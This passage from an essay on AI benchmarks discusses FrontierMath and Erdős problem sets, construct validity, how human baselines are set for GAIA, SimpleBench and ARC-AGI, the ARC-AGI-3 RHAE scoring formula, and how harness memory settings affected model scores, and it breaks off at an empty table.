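AI systems have since solved several of the problems, but it has not always been clear which solutions should count. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes the first case, in which a model proved a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson had published in 2019 but failed to prove. Epoch AI later removed the problem because it was not notable enough. In late July, David Turturean, working mainly with GPT-5.6 Pro, solved a "solid result" problem about a group from number theory. When the M23 polynomial problem was solved in August, Epoch AI first credited humans, because one of the solvers said that nobody could draw a sharp line between human and AI reasoning. A day later it provisionally marked the Hadamard matrix problem as solved by AI, after Anthropic credited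 three people and Claude. In September it introduced the label "human + AI" for cases in which AI was instrumental but did not work alone, and relabelled several problems.

Epoch AI also had to drop the knot problem and one about surfaces because their verifiers could not identify correct solutions reliably enough. So although a program checks the solutions, people still have to decide whether the problem matters, whether the program checks the right thing and who deserves the credit. Daniel Litt, a member of the editorial board, predicted this in Epoch AI's commentary on the benchmark, calling human review "essential". The verifiers are also expensive to write, so Epoch AI sells access to them to cover part of the cost. By September 2026, OpenAI was the only buyer.

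The benchmark produces no percentage score. Epoch AI retires a problem once somebody publishes a solution, because later systems could look it up. It also estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution that a verifier could accept, so nobody knows the maximum score. As Litt remarked, nobody will know when the benchmark is saturated.

The results of a related benchmark include failures as well as successes, whereas an announcement of solved problems would leave the failures out. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 significant problems that the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose from the 652 then unsolved on his list of questions posed by Paul Erdős. A system has to prove or disprove each in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check, on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 and four other models solved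 none. Further attempts with larger budgets raised Astra's total to five. Each successful attempt cost less than $1,400, but all attempts together cost more than $220,000, so nearly all of the money went on failures.

Requiring a proof in Lean adds work. When an OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture, the written proof was 18 pages long, but the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mostly because it also had to prove a deep result missing from Lean's library. A system may therefore solve a problem but run out of budget before it finishes the Lean proof.

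In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model succeeded at least partly on about 9% of them. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as full solutions, or about 6% of all the problems posed.

Optimization tasks have no fixed maximum either. In AlgoTune, a system receives a working numerical program and has to write a faster one that still gives valid results. The score is the old running time divided by the new one, so cutting the time from 12 seconds to 4 scores 3. A human solution can serve as a reference point, but a system that beats it can keep improving. Epoch AI expects such tests to remain relevant even if AI does all the work, because somebody will always want to save resources.

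People who favour open problems object to easy tasks partly because of how designers select them. If designers keep only the puzzles that current models fail, the benchmark depends on those models' particular weaknesses. Epoch AI chose its problems because mathematicians cared about them, regardless of whether they would be hard for AI. Dan Romik, another member of the board, called their open status an honest signal of difficulty. A solution to an open problem is also useful in itself, unlike a solved grid puzzle.

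The need for a verifier favours problems that ask for a concrete object, and Epoch AI warned that AI might be especially good at these. In July 2026, Romik expected AI breakthroughs over the next year to be mostly counterexamples and rare objects. But only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results in October were counterexamples, so AI's success in mathematics extends beyond this type. The benchmark still misses the other types, because a verifier could check a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, but not a proof of it.

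### Is a solved problem a sign of understanding?

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to using mathematical problems as a benchmark at all. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

Famous problems used to mark progress in mathematics, because anyone who solved one had almost certainly found a new idea. Colleagues then spent years discussing and simplifying it until it could go into a textbook. Supervisors also give students problems to develop their skill. The medallists warned that if companies produce solutions faster than anyone can absorb them, the solutions will no longer bring these benefits, and there may be fewer fruitful questions to work on.

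The reasoning is similar to Chollet's point about chess. Solving a problem is good evidence of insight in a person, but a machine may solve it without insight.

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, agreed with much of the declaration but refused to sign it. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), he wrote that mathematicians differ in temperament. Some seek understanding in order to solve problems, rather than the other way round, and he did not want to tell them that their attitude was wrong. But he also gave an example that supports the medallists. At about 11 he tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. While trying, he discovered how the differences between successive powers behave, and he understood the topic much better when he later met it in class.

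Two other replies appeared in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that mathematicians' idea of understanding has always changed with their tools, and that they routinely use theorems they don't fully understand. He wrote that if celebrated problems turn out to be easy for machines, that is itself a discovery. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agreed that understanding matters most, but pointed out that universities had for decades rewarded researchers for the number of papers they published, and so could hardly blame machines for becoming efficient at producing them.

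None of the replies shows that solving a problem proves understanding, and the objection seems right as a criticism of benchmarks. A verifier can confirm only that a system produced a solution. Bloom had already advised readers of Epoch AI's results to study the methods and ask whether they are new and whether they help with other problems. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, suggested a different proxy, the "motivated explanation", and wanted good ones to earn the credit that has so far gone to new proofs. But somebody would have to judge whether each explanation is good, so a benchmark built on this idea would no longer be cheap to score.

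### Construct validity

Social scientists have long dealt with the same question in their own tests. They use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. In *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues give the example of racing someone at sudoku to find out who is smarter. The times may be accurate, but they are poor evidence of intelligence.

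Designers can check whether a test's results agree with those of other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and whether the test reflects the conditions in which people will use that ability (ecological validity). They also have to look for other skills that affect the score. Suppose a model knows the answers to 80 questions out of 100 but puts only 60% of its answers into the format the scoring program requires. If its formatting errors are unrelated to whether it knows the answer, it will score 48. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the extra skill separately, which in this case would show that most of the missing points come from formatting.

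For *Measuring what Matters*, a 2025 systematic review, 29 experts used a common set of questions to examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. About half of the papers did not clearly define what their benchmarks were meant to measure, and only 16% used statistical methods to compare models. The vast majority fell short of good practice in at least one of five areas. This last finding is less serious than it sounds, because if benchmarks met each standard 80% of the time, independently of the others, 67% would still miss at least one. The missing definitions are a more serious problem, because nobody can tell whether a test measures "reasoning" if its designers have not said what they mean by it.

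By this standard, Chollet's benchmark has an unusual strength, because he derived the test from a definition of intelligence. Its ecological validity is much weaker, because few people need to recolour small grids. Designers who want tests to resemble real work consider this the main fault of easy puzzles.

### Real work

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) write in *Agents' Last Exam* that AI systems have beaten one benchmark after another with little effect on economic output. They also think that progress in a field tends to speed up once it has a widely used test with checkable answers. If that is true, replacing puzzles with valuable work in benchmarks would shift research effort towards that work.

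Their benchmark has 1,490 tasks from 55 fields, and more than 250 specialists helped to build it. It admits a task only if it meets three conditions:

- **Representativeness.** The task matches professional practice, including the software that specialists would really use.
- **Complexity.** It is a complete piece of work that takes a specialist substantial time. Applying a colour filter to a video is too little, but moving a running cheetah from one video into another qualifies, because it involves tracking the animal, cutting it out and matching the colours.
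- **Verifiability.** A program can compare the result with a reference, or a clear list of criteria settles the matter.

Specialists submit projects they have already completed, often over days or weeks. Reviewers accept them or send them back for revision. Engineers turn each accepted project into a task that runs on a virtual computer and try it out. A committee of specialists then checks that the reference result is correct and that the scoring is neither impossibly narrow nor too generous. During the test, the AI agent sees the instructions and input files but not the reference result. To limit contamination, Sun and colleagues released only 150 of the tasks.

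Real work usually requires human judges, but Sun and colleagues avoided them by doing the expensive part beforehand. Their rules exclude "design a role-playing game with monsters", because no program can check whether the design is good. They allow reproducing an existing game, because a program can compare the copy's maps and characters with the original's. This makes the tasks somewhat less realistic, since a studio would be more likely to pay for a new design than for a copy.

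Initial scores on Agents' Last Exam were low. The best combination, OpenAI's Codex harness with GPT-5.5, scored less than 50% on the easiest tier and less than 10% on the hardest, compared with 82% on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

Other researchers accept scoring by human judgement. Epoch AI points to CRUX, a collaboration that evaluates AI in real settings where nobody can specify success neatly or score it automatically. Epoch AI also suggests using institutions that already judge people's work. An AI system could try to win a short-story contest, publish an article in a law review or earn a best-paper award at a conference.

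The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, was an early example. Contestants write proofs for six problems, and judges award up to seven points for each, giving partial credit for incomplete solutions. The official judges marked Google DeepMind's solutions by the same criteria as the pupils' and gave them 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. The AI researchers did not have to invent a marking system, because the organisers had refined theirs over decades. OpenAI reported the same score, but former medallists recruited by the company had marked its solutions, rather than the official judges.

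Tests of real work are better evidence of usefulness than any grid puzzle, but they make it harder to tell why a model failed. An agent that spends hours on an engineering project and delivers a bad result may have misread a drawing, forgotten an instruction or reasoned badly at one step. Epoch AI thinks reasoning benchmarks still have a role because they can test one of these possible causes separately.

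## How "easy for humans" is established

When designers say that people can do a set of tasks, they may mean every person, the average person, a few hand-picked testers or at least one person in a group. These meanings can give very different figures, as they did for ARC-AGI-1, Chollet's first set of grid puzzles. In an independent study, 1,729 online workers tried its public tasks, with ten people on each. They averaged 64% on the evaluation tasks, but 99% of those tasks were solved by at least one of the ten. Two earlier testers had scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks and had solved all 100 between them. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post that collects these figures, points out that the 98% listed for people on the official leaderboard is a single tester's score.

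The 2003 definition of a CAPTCHA avoids this ambiguity by specifying both the share of the population that passes and how often those people pass. Benchmark designers usually publish only one number, and what it measures varies. The table compares SimpleBench with three benchmarks mentioned earlier. SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, some of them trick questions.

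| Benchmark | Who took the test | What the human figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Paid annotators in the US | Correct answers to questions that passed a check | 92% |
| SimpleBench | Nine people without specialist knowledge | Average score | 83.7% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 407 members of the public | Tasks that at least two people solved | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | About ten members of the public per game | Games that at least two people completed | 100% |

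### Paid annotators and small groups

GAIA's 92% human score comes from well-educated, paid annotators. Mialon and colleagues hired them from the data company Surge AI. All were based in the United States, and the lowest qualification the paper lists for them is a bachelor's degree. The paper gives percentages rather than a headcount, but the age and sex figures are consistent with a group of 23. The question writers and checkers came from the same pool, so the checkers probably had more practice than most people.

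The calculation also favours people. Two new annotators answered each of 623 draft questions. A question counted as valid if both agreed with its writer, or if one agreed and the other had made a mistake. The human score is the percentage of answers to valid questions that were correct. Since at least one of the two answers to every valid question was correct, the score could not have fallen below 50%. A score of 92% means that both annotators were right on about 84% of the valid questions.

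The filter is justified because only 68% of the draft questions were valid as written, and only 47% at the hardest level. A sensible answer to an ambiguous question doesn't show a lack of ability. The 92% therefore measures how often a careful graduate gets a well-posed question right, which is a narrower claim than "humans score 92%" suggests.

SimpleBench has the opposite problem, because its baseline is simple to calculate but rests on only nine people. Its makers call this a small sample, and according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page, the participants answered only some of the questions. If individual scores typically differed from the average by about ten percentage points, the true average could plausibly lie anywhere from 76% to 91%. That range includes the 81.9% scored by the best model on the site, so the sample is too small to establish that the model is still behind. The range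 also just includes an earlier, more optimistic claim by the benchmark's creator, Philip, in *Simple Bench*, that English speakers can score 90% or more.

Designers may call a problem simple even if most people would fail it. *SIMPLE*, a set of 225 reasoning problems, follows the principle that at least 10% of high-school pupils should be able to solve each one, given a pen, unlimited paper and an hour.

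### Two solvers out of ten

The ARC Prize Foundation tested far more people for ARC-AGI-2. The 407 volunteers worked alone at computers in 90-minute sessions and received between $115 and $150 per session, plus $5 for each task they solved. *ARC-AGI-2* reports that they solved 62% of the 13,405 test grids they attempted. A completed task took 2.7 minutes on average, about half the 5 minutes that the foundation's later paper on ARC-AGI-3 gives for ARC-AGI-2.

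A task qualified if at least two people solved it within their first two attempts. Where a task had several test grids, as about a third of the candidates did, one correct grid was enough. The foundation also used the results to make its sets comparable, so that average human accuracy on the public, semi-private and private evaluation tasks differed by no more than one percentage point. (The semi-private tasks are the ones it uses to test commercial models.)

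No individual scored the 100% shown on the leaderboard. On average, each participant tried only about 33 of the 1,848 candidate grids. The forum post estimates from a chart in the paper that an average of 4.8 people solved each semi-private task. Nine or ten people tried each one, which implies an average success rate of about half, or 53% at most. The paper reports an average of 75% across all tasks, but this includes a large training set of easier puzzles.

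People may not have done better for several reasons. Some tasks may be hard, and others may have more than one defensible answer, so finding the official one takes luck. Participants may also have skipped difficult tasks to earn more, since they had a fixed time and were paid for each task they solved. If many did so, the 53% underestimates what people can do when they try.

For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation held smaller sessions several times a week at a testing centre in San Francisco. Participants saw each game once, without instructions, and were asked to stop after about 20 minutes, with a hard limit at 30. People and models received the same short prompt. About ten people tried each game, and a game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of them completed every level. If a game failed, its developer watched recordings of the sessions to see where people got stuck, then revised it.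 *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants and 414 candidate games, of which 135 made it into the benchmark. (The foundation's later release of human data gives 458 participants.)

The foundation excluded a small number of participants who had rushed through the games and abandoned the difficult ones. It thought they had misunderstood the payment scheme, but they may have skipped hard games deliberately to earn more, since each completed game paid $5. Excluding them makes sense if the aim is to find out what people can do with some effort, but it also raises the human success rate.

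A threshold of two solvers lets in some games that few people can complete. If only one person in ten can complete a game, there is a 26% chance that at least two people in a random group of ten will complete it. The chance is 99% for a game that half of all people can complete. The rule therefore rarely rejects reasonably easy games, but it doesn't distinguish them from hard games that passed by chance.

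Two solvers are enough to show that a person can find the answer from the information given, but designers have to know how many people fail before they can call the task easy. The two solvers are unlikely to have succeeded by chance, because the foundation rejected levels that random key presses would solve more than once in 10,000 tries, except for some introductory ones.

### What the released data show

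This can be checked for the 25 public games using ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, which lists 342 plays. Of these, 145 (42%) ended with the whole game completed. In 15 of the games, fewer than half of the players finished. One game with a low success rate accounts for 54 of the plays, but weighting the games equally raises the average only to 45%.

The games vary greatly in difficulty. All ten players completed the game r11l, but only two of fourteen completed bp35. A count of completed games does not show how far the other players got. Most of those who failed to complete bp35 got a long way, and its ten best players all completed at least six of its nine levels, but three of the ten players of ka59 completed no levels.

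These results probably also overstate how well people would do on the private games used for official scores, because the foundation deliberately made the public games easier. It has not released comparable data for the private games. All of this is consistent with the claim that humans can solve every game, but a typical person who played the whole benchmark would leave many games unfinished.

### Relative Human Action Efficiency

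The foundation also uses the human data to score machines. The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE, pronounced "ray"). It depends on how many levels a system completes and on how many actions it needs compared with people. Thinking is free, so only moves in the game count. Under the current rules, in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the calculation has four steps:

1. **Human baseline.** For each level, rank the first-time players who completed it by their number of actions and take the median player. If the number of players is even, take the slower of the two in the middle, for example the third of four.
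2. **Level score.** Divide the human baseline *h* by the machine's number of actions *a*, and square the result. The most a level can score is 1.15, and an unfinished level scores 0.
3. **Game score.** Take a weighted average of the level scores in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. If the machine did not finish the game, its score can't exceed the weight of the levels it completed divided by the weight of all levels.
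4. **Total score.** Average the scores of all games.

For a game with *n* levels, of which the machine completes the first *k*, the level score is

S = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

and the game score is the smaller of these two quantities:

(1 × S₁ + 2 × S₂ + … + n × Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

(1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

Suppose a game has five levels, with human baselines of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 actions. (The real public games have six to ten levels.) A machine completes the first three levels in 10, 40 and 60 actions and then fails.

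| Level | Human baseline | Machine's actions | Level score | Weight | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | failed | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | not reached | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 2.25 and the weights to 15, so the machine scores 15%. The limit for unfinished games, 6/15 or 40%, makes no difference here. The machine completed 60% of the levels but lost most of the credit because later levels have more weight and it needed twice as many actions as the baseline on two of the levels it completed. Without the square it would have scored 23%. The foundation chose the square to separate systems that are nearly as efficient as people from those that waste many moves.

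The foundation's paper is inconsistent about the cap. Its text limits a level's score to 115%, but its formula applies the cap of 1.15 before squaring, which would allow 132%. The current rules cap the squared value, and ARC Prize's notes on its scoring software describe the same method. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) also capped the squared value when they evaluated their own system in *Schema*. The difference matters for machines that are faster than people on some levels and slower on others. If a machine reaches the cap on the first four levels of the five-level game, the current rules let it use about 20% more actions than the baseline on the last level and still score 100% for the game. The paper's formula would let it use about 68% more.

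ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) dates these rules to 14 April. Before then, the baseline was the second-best player's performance on each level, and no level could score more than 100%. The foundation had found a level on which an unlucky early choice made the lowest number of moves unreachable, so a strict baseline penalised players for bad luck. It had also seen players beat the baseline on almost every level and still score below 100% because of one weak level. The foundation says the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point, for both people and machines.

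After the launch, momom2 objected in a forum comment, *momom2's shortform*, that the foundation defines the human score as 100% without reporting what the average person scores. The objection is sound because the median covers only players who completed the level, so people who got stuck don't affect it. In the public game sp80, two of twelve players finished, and the slower of the two sets the baseline for the last level.

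The released data allow a rough estimate of what people would score. For five of the public games, the data list exactly ten plays and the number of levels each player completed. Even if every player had been fully efficient on every level they completed, their average score could be at most 67%, because scores for unfinished games are capped. On two of the five games, the average would be below 50%. An RHAE of 100% is therefore well above what an ordinary visitor to the testing centre achieves, though a machine can reach it without beating the best players.

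Other benchmarks of this kind use different human standards. Zeng and colleagues also tested their system on DiG-bench, a set of 70 text games, each of which at least one person won on the first attempt. On MazeBench, a large maze with 100 gems, they compared it with the top 50 players on the public leaderboard, who had played for 37 hours on average and collected a median of 29 gems. "Human level" on MazeBench therefore refers to the performance of some of the game's keenest players.

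### When people disagree with the answer key

People can also score badly on an easy question because the official answer is wrong, or because there is no single right answer. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) checked nine benchmarks of social and common-sense reasoning for these problems. They took 30 questions from each and recruited 117 people online. Participants set a slider between 0 and 100 for each possible answer, instead of choosing one, and then rated their own confidence in the same way.

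On average, people agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time. Agreement was highest for simple ethical questions, at 88%, and lowest for judging whether a remark is supportive, at 45%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. For the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art," the official answer is "unsupportive," but participants rated its supportiveness 69 out of 100 on average.

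A machine that scores 95% on such a benchmark is better than people at predicting the judgements of whoever wrote the answer key, but it may be no better at recognising support. Ying and colleagues therefore recommend collecting answers from many people and comparing a model with the full range of responses, including how unsure people are. This suits questions about humour or morals, but it would make little sense for a clinical trial's enrolment figure, which has one correct value.

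The 69.7% figure shouldn't be taken as typical of benchmarks, because Ying and colleagues deliberately chose subjective tasks. They said their advice may not apply to ARC-AGI, which they described as a test of abstract reasoning at the level of the best human experts. Its designers would probably disagree with that description, which shows that calling a benchmark "easy for humans" establishes little without data.

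Researchers may also overestimate how well people perform. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* argues that this happened with one test of language comprehension. People and the weaker models both had particular trouble with questions that invited a reasonable inference, so the models' apparent defect was partly due to the questions.

Better reporting would prevent many of these misunderstandings. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, developers should state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the model's. If there is no human baseline, developers should explain why. These requirements could apply to other subjects too. If GAIA had followed them, it would have reported the missing headcount, and ARC-AGI-2 would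 have reported the average person's result next to the 100%.

### Bodies, eyes and culture

Even when a human baseline is measured carefully, a task may be easy for people because they have bodies, good eyesight and a shared culture, rather than because of their intelligence. A person looking at an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle sees coloured shapes at once, while a model that receives the same grid as rows of numbers first has to work out which cells belong together. Designers who keep only the tasks that people find easy may therefore be selecting tasks that suit human eyesight.

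Supporters of ARC-AGI reply that its tasks rely only on core knowledge, the assumptions that people are thought to be born with. The tasks exclude most of culture by design. Developers also know which assumptions a machine needs, so they can build them in or train for them. They could not do this for a test that drew on everything a person has learned from twenty years of everyday life.

Some evidence supports this reply. In the ARC-AGI-2 sessions, the foundation asked participants about their occupation and their experience with technology, programming, mathematics and puzzles. None of these was clearly related to performance. If the puzzles depended on a skill that programmers learn, programmers should have done better.

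But comparing participants with each other can't reveal an advantage they all shared. All of them could use a computer, and most had probably seen a video game. ARC-AGI-3 bans cultural symbols, but it still has levels, and at least one of its games gives the player three lives. Somebody who has never played a video game could work out what the lives are for, but would need more moves to do it, and the score counts moves. The reply is also weaker for eyesight than for culture, because a list of assumptions about objects doesn't give a model a quick way to see them.

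GAIA's human score of 92% comes from a test limited by language and culture, as Mialon and colleagues acknowledge. All the questions are in standard English, and many depend on English web pages, but about 80% of the world's population doesn't speak English and about half of the web is in other languages. This matters little if GAIA is a test of assistants for people who use the English-language web, but it matters more if the 92% is supposed to show what humans in general find easy. ARC-AGI has a similar limitation because its testers all came to sites in California. To find out how much of their success was due to culture, the ARC Prize Foundation would have to test people who have rarely used a screen.

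## What failure on an easy task shows

When a leading model fails a puzzle that ordinary people can solve, it may lack an ability, as supporters of easy tasks infer. It may instead have the ability but be unable to use it through the test's interface, or it may have had no practice with that kind of task.

Imagine a strong chess player who loses badly on an unfamiliar website. She may be weaker than people think, the website may show her only half the board, or she may keep confusing its odd symbols for the pieces. Showing her the whole board, or giving her an hour to learn the symbols, would help to settle the matter. Researchers can do much the same with a model:

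| Explanation of a low score | What should raise the score |
|---|---|
| Missing ability | A more capable model, with the same harness |
| Unsuitable interface | A different harness, with the same model |
| Lack of practice | Training on similar tasks, with little gain on other kinds of task |

A model can fail an easy task for several reasons at once. In 2023, GPT-4 answered 15% of the GAIA questions using plugins that the researchers had picked for it. Without a browser, it could not have opened the register of clinical trials, and that failure would not have been evidence of poor reasoning. Even with the plugins, it failed most of the questions, so the interface was at most part of the problem.

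### How the gaps closed

A performance gap between people and machines that reflects a deep limitation of current AI should last for a while, but several gaps have closed quickly. On SimpleBench, a set of everyday trick questions, the best model scores within two percentage points of the nine-person human baseline.

ARC-AGI-1 stayed hard for machines the longest. In the 2024 competition, five years after its release, the best program scored 53.5% using test-time training, in which a program adjusts its neural network on the example grids of new puzzles before answering. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering. It scored 75.7% on 100 semi-private tasks, and 87.5% with far more computing power. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed ten entries at exactly 98.5% and none higher. The few remaining tasks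 may be faulty rather than hard, since so many different models stopped at the same score.

ARC-AGI-2 reopened the gap between humans and machines, but for a much shorter time. In June 2025 the best model in ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best* was Claude Opus 4, which scored 8.6%. That December, the start-up Poetiq scored 75% on the public tasks using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and software it had built around the model, for less than $8 per task, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% in November 2026.

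These are large commercial models, and running them can cost a lot. In ARC Prize's offline competition, teams submit programs that must run within a fixed computing budget, which ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* puts at $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each. The 2025 winner, a team from the chip company NVIDIA, scored 24%. The 2026 results came out on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Yi-Chia Chen had won with 91.25% and that four teams had passed 85%, the target for the grand prize. So by the end of 2026, solving the puzzles didn't require a leading commercial model or much money.

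The models of 2025 may still have lacked the ability when they failed. But people were wrong if they took the early failures as a sign that machines would need many years to catch up. ARC Prize (2025) had written that easy tasks expose gaps that do not close spontaneously through "scaling up", and that closing them takes new ideas. We can't tell from the scores whether this was right, because companies made their models larger and changed how they trained them at the same time.

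### ARC-AGI-3 and the missing memory

The gap between humans and AI models opened again when ARC-AGI-3, the set of unexplained games, came out on 25 March 2026. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, no leading model reached 1%. The best verified score at launch was about 0.5%. Later models did no better at first, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scoring 0.43% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scoring 0.18%.

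To find out why GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 failed, ARC Prize Foundation staff reviewed 160 replays of their games, along with the reasoning the models wrote as they played. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three systematic patterns of error. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* presents these as the reason both models scored below 1%. On this reading, the models were bad at reasoning about new situations.

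In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a commentary published that month, called the figure "scandalous" for a model otherwise so capable. OpenAI was puzzled too, because the same model had solved a long-standing problem in graph theory and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's researchers read some of the replays, as the foundation had done, but reached a different conclusion, which they published in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

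They found that the official harness made the model forget things in two ways. First, it discarded the model's private reasoning after each move. The model could still see its earlier moves and its brief comments on them, but not the plans and conclusions behind them. If it had worked out on one move that grey blocks stop its piece, it had to work this out again on the next unless it had put it in a comment.

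The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the conversation grew longer than 175,000 characters. A screen of 64 by 64 cells takes at least 4,096 characters, so the model could see at most the last 42 screens. In a longer game, it could no longer see the early moves in which it had tried out the controls.

OpenAI reran the games with two settings that it uses in its products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation, and compaction replaces the history with a summary when it grows too long. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. It also spent less time thinking before each move because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch.

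OpenAI also estimated from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester would score 48%. If that is right, GPT-5.6 Sol with a working memory scored about ten points below the average tester. On the leaderboard, where the human score is 100% and the model's was 7.8%, the gap looked about nine times as large.

The replays alone could not have shown which explanation was right, because a model that reasons badly and a model that reasons well but can't remember its last conclusion will both contradict themselves from one move to the next. The only way to tell the two apart was to change the memory and keep the model the same.

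However, comparisons between companies became harder. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared OpenAI's 38.3% on the public games with the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 had scored a few days earlier on the semi-private games, which are harder. With the same official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol did nearly twice as well on the public games as on the semi-private ones, so its lead over Opus 5 may not have been real.

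### Whose memory counts

The ARC Prize Foundation had left such aids out because it wanted a simple harness that would treat every company's model alike and expose the model's own weaknesses. It also had evidence that a more elaborate harness could mislead. The Decoder reported that with a hand-built harness a model scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another. People had built strategies into the harness that suited the first game but were useless in the second. In Chollet's terms, those strategies are prior knowledge supplied by the developers, and the model should get no credit for them.

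OpenAI argued that memory is part of the system. It trains its models to think in private messages and keep them, and ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, run the models this way. A harness that discards the messages therefore tests a setup that hardly any customers use.

These arguments are compatible because they concern different kinds of help. A hand-built strategy contains what a person learned about the game, while a memory contains only what the model learned. Chollet made this distinction in his response, which The Decoder added to its article. He ruled out any harness that is built for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that a company offers to all its customers and did not develop for ARC-AGI-3. Companies would then use different settings, which he called "a potential parity issue", but he found this acceptable if they clearly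 reported the settings and the cost.

ARC Prize's current testing policy therefore allows it to report two results for each model, labeled separately. One uses the Standard harness, which is the same for every company and lets the model carry forward notes of its own choice. The other uses the Provider Adapter harness, which uses the company's own methods for managing a long conversation, such as retained reasoning and compaction.

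There is still a good case for the Standard harness. The foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to win the games when it has all the necessary information and only has to decide what to write down. The foundation can also read the notes, but with the Provider Adapter it can't see the reasoning the model keeps between moves, so it knows less about how the model won. However, I would not expect a person to do well either if they had to rely on notes for everything they had thought a minute ago, and the human testers never had to.

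### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores on the semi-private games for both harnesses and six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts. The cost of each run is in brackets, to the nearest thousand dollars.

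| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,000) | 98.4% ($18,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,000) | 98.4% ($19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning effort did. In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) pointed out that Astra did far better with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. Constantin also objected to a popular comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores come from different harnesses. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still an eightfold increase in two months.

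The table shows that, with the Standard harness, Astra did worse at low effort than at none, which is odd but fits OpenAI's account of the problem. The harness deletes private reasoning but keeps visible notes, so at low effort the model may lose some thinking that it would have written in its notes if it had no private reasoning. At higher effort, the extra thinking may make up for the loss.

More thinking also made most runs cheaper, presumably because a model that understands a game finishes it in fewer moves. People were still much cheaper. The foundation paid its human testers $115 for a session of about nine games, or $12.78 per game before bonuses. Astra's best run cost $18,817, which is at least $171 per game, since the benchmark has only 110 games outside the public set. The foundation also calculated that the electricity to power a brain for one game would cost less than a tenth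 of a cent.

Astra, run with the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Leading models showed an almost binary pattern, in which they generally played a game about as efficiently as people once they understood it. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more exploration than people even after they learned to win, as programs that try everything did.

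Other models soon caught up. By late November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. Faisal gave some of the results by harness in December:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
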